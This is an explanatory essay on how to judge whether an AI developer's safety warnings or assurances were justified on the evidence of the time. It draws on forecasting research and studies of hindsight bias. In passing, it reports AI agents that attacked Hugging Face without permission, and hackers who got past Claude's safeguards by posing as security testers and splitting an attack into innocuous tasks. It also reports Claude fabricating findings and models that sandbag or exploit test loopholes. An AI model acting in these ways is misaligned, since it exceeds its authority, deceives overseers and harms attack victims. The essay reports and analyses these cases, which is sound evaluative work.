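# Judging whether an AI developer's safety claim was justified when it was made

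## What it means for a safety claim to be justified

An AI developer makes a *safety claim* when it tells the public how dangerous or safe one of its systems is. In a *warning*, the developer says the system is or may be dangerous, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic did with its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. An *assurance* is a claim that a system is safe enough or that the developer has the risks under control. Developers usually have to make these claims around the time they release a model, when nobody yet knows what people will do with it. Anyone who judges a claim later knows, or thinks they know, what people did with the model, which makes it harder to judge the claim fairly.

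Suppose a developer finishes a model that writes fluent, persuasive emails. Its staff try it out for a few afternoons, become alarmed, and announce that criminals could use it to defraud people on a large scale. They haven't tested the emails on real readers or compared them with the templates that fraudsters already use. Two years later, nobody has reported a wave of fraud traced to the model.

Two years without known large-scale fraud don't show whether the warning was justified, because several explanations fit. The model may never have been good enough for the job, or it may have been good enough but criminals had cheaper methods. The announcement may have pushed email providers to tighten their filters, or the fraud may have happened without anyone tracing it. And if the staff privately put the chance of large-scale fraud at one in ten, its absence was the most likely outcome from the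 start. The warning's real weakness was already visible on the day of the announcement, since a few afternoons of informal use are not enough evidence for a claim about large-scale fraud.

### Four questions

Arguments about cases like this tend to run four questions together:

1. Was the claim true?
2. Did the evidence of the day support it?
3. Did the speaker believe it?
4. Did the developer act sensibly on it?

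The answer to the first question depends heavily on the claim's wording. For example, "Criminals could use this model for fraud" can be true even if no criminal ever does, but "Criminals will use this model for fraud within a year" is false if the year passes without a case.

A safety claim was *justified at the time* if the evidence the developer had, or should have gathered, by that date supported it, whatever happened later. The definition includes evidence the developer should have gathered because otherwise a developer could protect itself by declining to look.

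A safety claim can be sincere without being justified, and justified without being sincere. The staff in the email case fully believed their warning but had little to base it on. Another developer might issue a warning to get a frightening headline for publicity, yet have solid test results to support it.

The answer to the fourth question also depends on the consequences of acting. Suppose the email developer had held the model back for a month to run a proper trial. A month's delay would do far less harm than large-scale fraud, so the delay could be sensible on evidence much too weak to support the announcement.

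The answer to the second question and what happened afterwards can combine in four ways. In this table the warning is always that criminals will use a model to break into company networks.

| | Events bore the warning out | Events did not bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified at the time** | In a careful trial, novices with the model's help break into test networks. The developer warns, and criminals later do the same to real companies. | The trial and the warning are the same. No such break-ins come to light. |
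| **Unjustified at the time** | The developer runs no trial and warns on a hunch. Criminals later break into real companies with the model's help. | The hunch and the warning are the same. No such break-ins come to light. |

Readers can't work out which row a warning belongs in from its column alone. After two quiet years, critics tend to choose the bottom right cell, while the developer's supporters tend to choose the top left after an attack. Neither group has looked at the trial. An assurance predicts the absence of harm, so for an assurance the columns swap. The same quiet period that makes a careful warning look foolish therefore makes a careless assurance look good.

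### Clifford's shipowner

The best-known argument for judging by the rows comes from the English mathematician William K. Clifford. His 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief* describes a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner knows that the ship is old, was only moderately well built, and has often needed repairs. People have suggested to him that she may not be seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. So he reminds himself that she has survived many voyages and storms, trusts Providence to look after the families on board, and dismisses his suspicions about builders and contractors as ungenerous. By the time she sails, he sincerely believes that she is sound. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

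Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths, since the evidence he had gave him "no right to believe" that the ship was sound. He then changes the ending so that the ship arrives safely and makes many more voyages. The owner, Clifford insists, is exactly as guilty as before and has merely escaped being found out. The fault lies in how the owner came by his belief. He had doubts about the ship and a way to settle them, but he talked himself out of them instead of having the ship checked.

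Clifford's second, less famous case is closer to a warning than to an assurance like the shipowner's. On an island, a group of agitators publicly accuse the followers of a minority religion of stealing children from their families to convert them. A commission investigates and finds the accused innocent, on evidence that the agitators could easily have obtained. Clifford again varies the story by supposing that a still better inquiry later proved the accusations correct. The agitators would announce that they had been right all along and ask people to believe them next time. Clifford still blames them, because they had no grounds for the accusations when they made them. A developer that warns of misuse on a hunch is likewise unjustified, even if the misuse later occurs.

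Clifford's general rule, that believing anything on insufficient evidence is always wrong, looks too strict for a developer with a new model, who will hardly ever have sufficient evidence of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) describes two refinements that make the rule more usable. The first is a companion rule, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen drew from Clifford's essay, against ignoring relevant evidence or dismissing it too easily. The duty to gather evidence comes from this rule. The second comes from John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that people should hold a belief only as firmly as the evidence warrants. By Locke's standard, the email developer would have been justified in speaking on the first afternoon if it had told the public that informal use had worried its staff and that nobody had yet tested the danger.

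William James, the American philosopher, replied to Clifford in 1896 that people sometimes may, and even must, make up their minds without sufficient evidence, provided that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the possibilities are live ones for the person choosing, the stakes are momentous, and the choice is forced, so that doing nothing amounts to choosing. James was writing about belief, but for a developer his conditions fit the decision to release a model much better than they fit the announcement about its safety. A developer that can't decide whether to release a model is withholding it for the time being, but nothing forces the developer to sound certain in public while it waits. Even Clifford thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities that don't yet justify belief, partly because acting and watching what follows is how they get better evidence.

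### What results are good for

The main objection to this standard is that, in practice, it can't correct anyone because it ignores results. Suppose a developer runs careful, well-documented tests before every warning, but the harms it warns of never occur. Each warning would count as justified on the evidence available at the time, so the developer could keep being wrong without ever being faulted. Its tests might measure something that has little to do with real misuse, and only results could reveal that. This is a real concern, since CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of a report written for policymakers, reports that tests before release do not always predict how systems behave in the real world.

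Evaluators should use results to judge a method over many cases, not to decide whether any single claim was justified. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) explain how this applies to American intelligence analysts, who, like AI developers, have to warn about things that may never happen. If an analyst gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the estimate could still have been right. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Across a large number of forecasts, an evaluator can check calibration (whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time) and discrimination (whether events that happen were given higher probabilities than events that don't).

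An observer can learn much more about a developer's risk estimates from many cases than from one. If a developer gives a 10% chance of serious misuse and is right about the odds, there will be no misuse 90% of the time, so an observer learns almost nothing from one case without misuse. If the developer gives the same estimate on thirty unrelated occasions and no misuse follows, the chance of that happening with correct odds is 0.9 to the thirtieth power, or about 4%. By then, something is probably wrong with how the developer makes its estimates. The record is also now part of the evidence available to the developer, so if it gives a thirty-first warning based on the same tests, it needs to explain why no misuse followed the first thirty.

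Tetlock and Mellers also give a reason to think that judging forecasters by single results changes their threshold for sounding an alarm without improving their skill at telling danger from safety. Critics who punish an agency for a missed attack push it to lower its threshold. The agency then raises more false alarms, loses credibility, and raises its threshold again, which makes another miss more likely. A developer that is ridiculed whenever it warns of a danger that doesn't appear will likewise learn to warn less, without necessarily learning to test better.

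This reply is weaker when applied to AI. Intelligence analysts make thousands of forecasts, but a developer issues only a handful of major warnings and rarely attaches a number to them, so its own record may never be long enough to check. It would help to pool warnings from several companies when those warnings rest on the same kind of test, but this would mean treating rather different models as comparable.

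Philosophers have also tried to explain why results feel so relevant to judging a single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two otherwise conscientious drivers who both forget to have their brakes checked. The brakes fail in both cars, and a child happens to be in the path of only one of them. Most people blame that driver more, though the two were equally careless. One explanation is that observers rarely know how careless someone was, so they treat the result as a clue. If they can establish the carelessness directly, the result is no longer useful for judging blame. Some philosophers disagree and hold that the driver who kills really is more to blame, and the law in many places punishes murder more heavily than attempted murder. Michael Zimmerman offers a middle position in which the unlucky driver is responsible for more things but is no more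 blameworthy. His position fits safety claims well. If two developers give equally careless assurances and a disaster follows only one of them, that developer is responsible for more, but the two assurances were equally unjustified.

### Why developers are a special case

If results serve mainly as a clue to what an observer can't see, people will be most tempted to judge by them when the evidence is hidden, as it usually is with AI developers. CADE notes that developers often keep key information proprietary. Outsiders may see the announcement and a few selected test results, while the full results, the failed tests and the internal disagreements stay inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for independent auditors with secure access to non-public information, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework". Many other industries already use such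 auditors. Until the AI industry does, outsiders often can't check the answer to the second of the four questions, so they fall back on the outcome, which they can see.

Developers also stand to profit from both warnings, which advertise a powerful product, and assurances, which make it easier to sell. The same executives may give both. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the blogger So8res (2026) complains that the heads of AI companies often admit that superintelligent machines might well wipe out humanity, yet keep building toward them. According to So8res, when a television interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether AI could kill all humans, he changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he put the chance of things going wrong at "not all that high". This is a hostile reading of one interview, and acknowledging a risk can be consistent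 with giving a low estimate of it, depending on the numbers. A financial interest is a reason to doubt a developer's sincerity and ask for the evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is missing. Nor does it indicate whether the claim is more likely to overstate or understate the risk, since developers can profit from either.

The last difference is that a developer can change the outcome it is predicting, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. Tetlock and Mellers call a forecast that prevents what it predicts a self-negating prophecy. Their example is that if someone in an intelligence agency had held usable information before September 11, 2001, the attacks would not have happened, and the correct forecast would have looked like a false alarm. Similarly, a developer that warns of misuse and then withholds its model has removed one route to the harm. Even if it releases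 the model, the warning may prompt defenders to repair their systems. The warning may also make misuse more likely by giving criminals an idea they didn't have.

### Three things to judge separately

A single announcement often contains up to three things that need to be judged separately. A *capability claim* is a statement about what a model can do. A *misuse forecast* is a prediction that people will use the model, or models like it, to cause harm. A *release decision* is the choice to publish, restrict, delay or withhold the model. Testing the model can settle a capability claim, but a misuse forecast also depends on what other people want and what tools they already have, and a release decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong in either direction.

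The email developer claimed that its model's emails would fool people without testing them on real readers. A modest trial before the announcement could have checked this capability claim, so the developer should have had that evidence. Its misuse forecast was weaker still, because a large fraud needs more than convincing emails, and nobody had asked whether fraudsters were short of them. Whether to release the model was a closer call. The staff had seen something that worried them and could have found out more in a month, so a short delay to investigate would have been reasonable even if the trial had then found nothing.

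## Establishing what was claimed and what was known

Before judging whether a safety claim was justified, an evaluator has to find out exactly what the developer claimed and what evidence it had at the time. Both are easy to get wrong, because people tend to remember the headline about an announcement instead of the announcement itself, and they credit the developer with knowledge that nobody had until later.

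### Step one: fix the claim

The evaluator finds the developer's original text, saves a dated copy because companies edit their web pages, and quotes the claim exactly. The evaluator also records the date, the speaker and the audience. A chief executive's essay on a personal website doesn't commit a company in the way its official safety report does, and a warning for security engineers can leave out explanations that the public would need.

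The evaluator then records how probable and severe the harm is supposed to be, by when it is supposed to occur, and which model or class of models the claim covers. The last is easy to overlook. According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-2 was a series of four models, the largest about twelve times the size of the smallest, so a warning about "GPT-2" could be true of one and false of another. If the text gives no probability or deadline, the evaluator should record the gap rather than guess.

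### Why "could" and "may" are hard to score

The missing part of a safety claim is usually the probability, because developers write that a model "could" or "may" cause harm. American intelligence analysts ran into the same problem in 1951. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes an official estimate he helped write, which called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

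Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded by assigning probabilities to a few phrases. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin of several points. They left "possible", "could", "may" and "might" off the scale because these words cover everything between impossible and certain.

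A claim that criminals could use a model for fraud is consistent with both a 1% chance and a 90% chance, and no result can count against it. If a fraud follows, the developer's supporters can call the claim a prediction, and if none does, they can point out that it only mentioned a possibility.

"Could" also has a second meaning. Kent observed that when analysts wrote that the Soviets "could develop" a certain radar, they sometimes meant that the Soviets were able to, without suggesting that they were doing so. Likewise, "the model could break into a bank" may be a claim about the model's capabilities or a forecast of misuse.

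Kent saw a use for these words. When an analyst has to mention something important but has no evidence for putting odds on it, the honest course is to call it "possible", with no modifier, so that readers can prepare. He objected to "serious possibility" and "may well" because they hint at odds without committing the writer to any. A developer that writes "could" about a new danger may be doing what Kent recommended, but then neither its critics nor its supporters can treat the sentence as a prediction.

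Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought precision would be wasted on readers who only wanted the general idea. Kent admitted there was some truth in this. Readers seem to share an understanding of a few words. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey in which respondents generally agreed on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents but disagreed a good deal about other expressions.

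The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, gives them an official scale for expressing likelihood in *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015). The seven bands are almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%), roughly even chance (45–55%), likely (55–80%), very likely (80–95%) and almost certain (95–99%). The scale doesn't include "could" or "may". Under the directive, analysts should also make the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome clear, partly so that others can check their accuracy.

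Under the same directive, analysts must distinguish likelihood from confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. A developer might put the chance of serious misuse at 10% but have little confidence in that number because it ran only three tests. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, and must explain the basis for both. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, which preceded the Iraq War, did not explain its confidence language. Congress then required reviews of how analysts express uncertainty.

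Even so, a writer in The Cipher Brief who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only a tiny percentage used the official scale, and that most analysts preferred plain "likely" and "unlikely". Since professional forecasters often don't give percentages, it would be unfair to fault a developer for not publishing them. But "could" is less informative than "likely" or "unlikely", which at least indicate whether the probability is above or below even odds.

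### Turning Amodei's warning into a forecast

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, issued a warning about swarms of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many people probably learned of it from the news. According to the summary of *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, an Axios story by Berkowitz (2026), the swarms could take over the internet in as little as six months. The headline of *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, by Franzen (2026), gave six to twelve months.

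The original is more guarded than the two news versions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote "it's my worry" that within six to twelve months "such a swarm could be capable" of seizing the whole internet through a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He added that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Both news versions leave out "it's my worry" and "be capable", which turns a worry about what a swarm would be able to do into something closer to a prediction of what one might do. *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) keeps the capability but makes the warning depend on the industry not slowing down. Amodei's own condition, about missing guardrails, applies to the damage growing even larger afterwards.

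"Such a swarm" refers to an incident earlier that year, in which agents inside OpenAI got onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei was imagining a swarm about as misaligned as those agents (as ready to pursue goals that its developers didn't intend) but more capable. He therefore assumed the misalignment and made a claim about capability. The claim has a speaker, a date (September 12, 2026), a rough deadline and a rough severity, but no probability. "Could be capable" also combines two words for possibility, which Kent advised against.

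One way to make it scorable is:

> By September 12, 2027, independent evaluators will have watched a swarm of AI agents from at least one company seize 90% of the computers in a sealed copy of a large network and hold them for a week against human defenders. The probability is for Amodei to supply.

The rewrite adds the 90%, the week and the sealed network, and Amodei might reject them. But "the entire internet" has to be replaced with something, because no botnet would ever reach every machine. The forecast will also fail if nobody runs the test, even if the capability exists. A forecast of an actual attack would be easier to check, for example that by the same date a swarm nobody had told to attack will have held 100 million real computers for a week. But that is a bolder claim than Amodei made, so he shouldn't lose credit if it fails.

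The probability has to come from Amodei. If he meant 70%, nothing happening would count against him, but if he meant 5%, that is the result he thought most likely. The essay also calls for the industry to slow down, which could keep the capability from arriving, so the forecast needs a clause that cancels it if the leading companies slow down, and a definition of slowing down. Later that month, the Associated Press reported, OpenAI delayed the launch of its newest model over safety concerns, and the definition should settle whether that counts. People who want to score the warning should agree on the wording before March 12, 2027, when Amodei's six months are up, because after that they could choose whichever reading suited the result.

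### Step two: rebuild the evidence

After establishing what was claimed, the evaluator lists the evidence that existed when the claim was made. This table ranks five common kinds of evidence, strongest first, by how much they usually support a misuse forecast.

| Kind of evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misuse | People have used a model to do this kind of harm. | Whether they could have done it as well without the model. |
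| Uplift trial | People do a harmful task better with the model than with existing tools. | Whether anyone will try it outside the trial. |
| Capability test | The model can do a certain task. | Whether that task was what held attackers back. |
| Expert judgement | Informed people find the harm plausible and can say why. | Whether they are right. |
| Analogy | Something similar has caused harm before, so the danger deserves a closer look. | Whether the similarity holds where it matters. |

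This ranking of evidence isn't fixed. A careful trial is better evidence than a badly documented attack, and a direct test is the best evidence for a capability claim. Before release, a developer can't have seen anyone outside the company misuse its model, so the best evidence available for a warning will often be an uplift trial, in which researchers give the model to one group and only existing tools to another, then compare how well they do. Warnings about biological weapons have relied heavily on these trials.

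Observed misuse comes first because it shows that somebody had both the motive and the means. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, who took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. This is strong evidence that criminals want such help. Anthropic tried to estimate the uplift in such cases by comparing the speed, scale and depth of attacks with and without AI, but could not measure it directly because no comparison group attempted the same thefts without a model.

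A capability test gives less support because a model may be good at something attackers can already do. Kapoor and colleagues showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 a piece of code from a recent security vulnerability, and both identified the flaw. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, so the demonstration couldn't show how much they would gain. Scores can also be misleadingly low or high. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes models that increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model may underperform when it detects a test, which makes its low score poor support for an assurance. It may also earn a high score through a loophole without having the skill being tested.

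Amodei's warning combines an observed event with his own judgement. The event, the Hugging Face attack, was not a case of misuse, since no person told the agents to attack. It supports the claim that a leading company's agents can attack targets that nobody assigned to them. His extrapolation from that incident to the whole internet depends on his judgement about how fast capabilities are growing, which he marked as his own by writing "in my opinion" and "my worry". As head of an AI company, he sees more than most people do but also has commercial interests in the subject. A swarm's success against a large test network would have supported the forecast much better than either the incident or his judgement.

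In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, Amodei (2026) complained about people who had demanded extreme action on AI "without having the evidence that would justify them". By his own standard, the forecast needs more support than his first proposal, which asked AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with access much like an employee's. That proposal could be sensible even if the chance of a takeover were small.

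### The marginal-risk framework

None of this evidence means much until the evaluator compares what people can do with the model to what they could do before. Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step procedure for making this comparison. They were writing about open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, but most of it works for any model. They applied the procedure to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six.

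1. **Name the threat.** The analyst states who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. Most of the studies did this well. Seger and colleagues, writing on cyberattacks, discussed the creation of malware only in broad terms and identified no clear attackers.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** The analyst works out how much of this harm already happens without the model. Gopal and colleagues warned that untrained people could obtain pandemic viruses, but didn't analyse how a lone attacker might go about it without AI.
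3. **Describe the existing defences.** Hazell's study of phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal from people, contained little analysis of how well email services and operating systems already block such messages.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The analyst asks what the model adds once the existing risk and defences are taken into account. Musser found that models make propaganda cheaper to write. But the study didn't establish whether the propaganda works, or what it costs to distribute, which is probably the larger expense.
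5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** New defences may reduce the added risk, and AI may help to build them. Gopal and colleagues proposed legal liability and insurance without evidence that either would work.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Hazell didn't examine the assumption that existing defences would fail. Musser spelled out several assumptions, including which kinds of propagandist would use the models and what it would cost them to avoid detection.

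Kapoor and colleagues wrote that a study with these gaps isn't necessarily flawed, but that on its own it can't show that open models have increased the risk to society. Such a study also can't rule out an increase. A developer that reassures the public by saying its model adds nothing new is making a claim about marginal risk, and that claim needs the same six steps as a warning.

How dangerous a model appears can depend on the baseline. An open model may look dangerous next to a web search but harmless next to a paid chatbot whose safeguards are easy to get around. Kapoor and colleagues allow for both comparisons and caution against assuming that a restricted release is safe. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each can truthfully report a tiny increase in risk while the total increase becomes large. An evaluator should therefore also ask for a comparison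 with what was available on a fixed date.

The results also go out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, the search for weaknesses in software. They knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that public software for AI-run attacks reproduced much of what a suspected state group had built the year before. The 2024 judgement wasn't careless, because Kapoor and colleagues had said what it depended on, but nobody could cite it as current evidence in 2026.

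Kapoor and colleagues also noted that the procedure can't weigh a model's benefits against its added risk, so it can't settle whether to release the model, and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that a comparison on release day can miss later changes, since users may retrain an open model and remove its safeguards. It also found that, more than two years after the 2024 paper, most evaluations still didn't systematically compare models with existing tools.

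### What the developer could have found out

The evaluator should list the evidence the developer had and, separately, the evidence it could have gathered with little effort or expense before making the claim. Almost any missing test looks obvious years later, so the second list should include a test only if the method existed at the time, the effort and expense would have been realistic, and there is reason to think the result could have changed the claim.

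Some of the gaps that Kapoor and colleagues found would take much more work to fill than others. Seger and colleagues didn't compare what an attacker could get from an open model with what was already on the internet. A small team could have made a rough comparison in a few days with a list of questions and a search engine. Someone studying phishing could send AI-written messages to their own test accounts and count how many the filters stop. Measuring how much phishing costs society, or how many people a propaganda campaign persuades, is a separate research project, and it would be unreasonable to expect a developer to finish one before saying anything.

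How much checking to expect before a claim also depends on the stakes and on how strong the claim is. A week of testing is a short delay before telling the world that a model can bring down power grids. If the developer has just discovered an attack in progress, a week may be too long, and the developer should warn people at once and say what it hasn't checked. ODNI similarly tells analysts to deliver their work in time for someone to act on it, while identifying important gaps in their knowledge and working to fill them.

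Evidence that a developer had but left out of its announcement belongs on the first list. If its staff ran five tests and the announcement mentioned only the two with alarming results, the evaluator should judge the claim against all five. Outside evaluators often can't do this, although legal duties to keep evidence may eventually lead to some of the omitted results being disclosed.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

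Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) shows how hard it is to judge a claim when the developer holds most of the evidence. The company announced that it had caught a group of hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organizations. The hackers had posed as staff of security firms running defensive tests and had split their attack into small tasks that looked innocent.

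Anthropic made several claims that need to be considered separately. It had "high confidence" that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. It said they had targeted roughly thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a handful of cases. It also said that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and it believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as login details that didn't work, and that the company could see only what people did with Claude.

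In this case, checking what was claimed already reveals two errors. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens with the hackers using Claude to "breach at least 30 different organizations", which wrongly describes about thirty targets as victims. Anthropic also misstated the attack's speed in a shorter summary, first giving it as thousands of requests per second, then correcting this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The company already had the evidence to get the figure right, because the requests had gone through its own service.

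Critics mostly objected to what the report left out. Investigators of a break-in usually publish hard evidence, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders can search for on their own systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the case, calls such evidence indicators of compromise. A security consultant quoted by The Stack complained that Anthropic hadn't given defenders any. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were off the shelf and that existing tools could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack, but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up and how often people had to step in.

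Easterly's question matters most for the 80 to 90% figure, which other researchers also doubted, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). The percentage depends on what counts as work. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of activity. In one example in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Measured by time, the human share of that stage could be from about 1% to 14%. None of these figures includes building the software that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and took a lot of human work. "80 to 90% of tactical work" may well be accurate, but a reader would be wrong to take it to mean that AI did 80 to 90% of all the work.

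There are good reasons to withhold some of this. Publishing the indicators would show the hackers how investigators had found them, and publishing the prompts would help imitators. Victims may not want anyone to know they were robbed. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, and that he couldn't reveal everything that pointed to China. But Anthropic could have disclosed how it calculated the percentage, and how often Claude's claimed successes were false, without giving attackers much help.

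How much an outsider can confirm depends on the claim. Researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT to automate much of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, so Anthropic's word wasn't the only evidence that AI can run large parts of an attack. Victims can check whether someone broke into their systems, and firms that received the indicators can search for the same hackers. Other intelligence teams can compare the attribution to China with what they know. Klein mentioned overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and a working day from nine to six with weekends off, which fits an office in China but doesn't prove much. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American company's closely watched model over one of their own. Only someone with access to Anthropic's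 logs can check what share of the work Claude did. The claim to be first is even harder to check, because the hackers' use of other companies' models would not appear in those logs.

Whether a claim was justified depends on the evidence the developer held, including evidence the public has never seen. An evaluator who can't see the logs should therefore record the 80 to 90% claim as unverified, rather than call it unjustified or accept it because the company says it has proof. An auditor with secure access, of the kind *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends, could settle the question without publishing anything useful to hackers. The developer can also publish more evidence itself. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic included indicators of compromise and noted that its attribution of one Russian operation matched public reporting and that Microsoft had independently described the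 method of theft.

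## Keeping the known outcome out of the judgement

An evaluator usually knows what happened after a developer made its safety claim, and that knowledge can bias the judgement in two ways. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was, which leads them to misjudge the odds the developer faced. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate the quality of a decision by how it turned out. An evaluator can therefore think worse of the developer because things went badly, even after judging the odds correctly.

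### Three sets of experiments

Research on hindsight bias began with Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities a short passage about an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He then asked how probable each of four endings had been. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a last line presenting a different ending as the true one, so three of the four read something false. Students given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while students told that the British won put it at 57%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with 80 to 100 students in each. All 24 endings he reported seemed more likely to the students who had read that they happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

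Some of that rise could be reasonable, since the result of a war can teach a reader something about the two armies. So Fischhoff gave 80 other students the endings and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. Their answers were still 9.2 points too high compared with those of students who had read no ending. In a third experiment, with 94 students, those who knew an ending had to guess what students elsewhere had answered without knowing it, and they overshot by 8.7 points. Their task was close to an evaluator's, which is to work out how likely a harm looked to somebody else at the time.

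The ending also changed which facts students considered important. According to one line of the passage, British officers had learned caution only after serious setbacks. Students who had read that the British won rated this line's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.1.

These students were judging probabilities, but Fischhoff also tested how people remember their own predictions, in a separate study with Ruth Beyth. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. A developer's staff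 may likewise honestly misremember how worried they were before a release.

To study outcome bias separately, an experimenter has to state the odds so that nobody can misjudge them. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 American undergraduates 15 medical decisions to rate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician performs a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Every student rated both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the gap smaller. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

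A student might suspect that a physician knows more than the description says. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. In one, a man turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people to judge whether someone had taken enough care, which is closer to judging a safety claim. Their 76 participants, all Stanford undergraduates, heard about half an hour of testimony on whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter. Ice or debris caught under the bridge could make the river flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the precaution was worth paying for if the yearly chance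 of a flood was above 10%. The witnesses and the 10% rule were the same for all the students, but some heard the testimony at a planning meeting before any flood, and the rest heard it at a trial after a flood had damaged a bakery.

At the meeting, 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator, while 29 of 51 (57%) at the trial held the city responsible for not having hired one. Trials encourage people to look for someone to blame, so the setting may explain part of the difference. But the students at the trial also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, which is consistent with hindsight bias. American courts worry about the same mistake in cases against companies, where they call it "fraud by hindsight". Professional training doesn't seem to prevent hindsight bias, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*.

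### How large the biases are

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know it. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations, and called it small. In the 2004 analysis, general-knowledge quizzes produced larger effects than real events, so the bias in judging a real warning may be below the 0.39 average.

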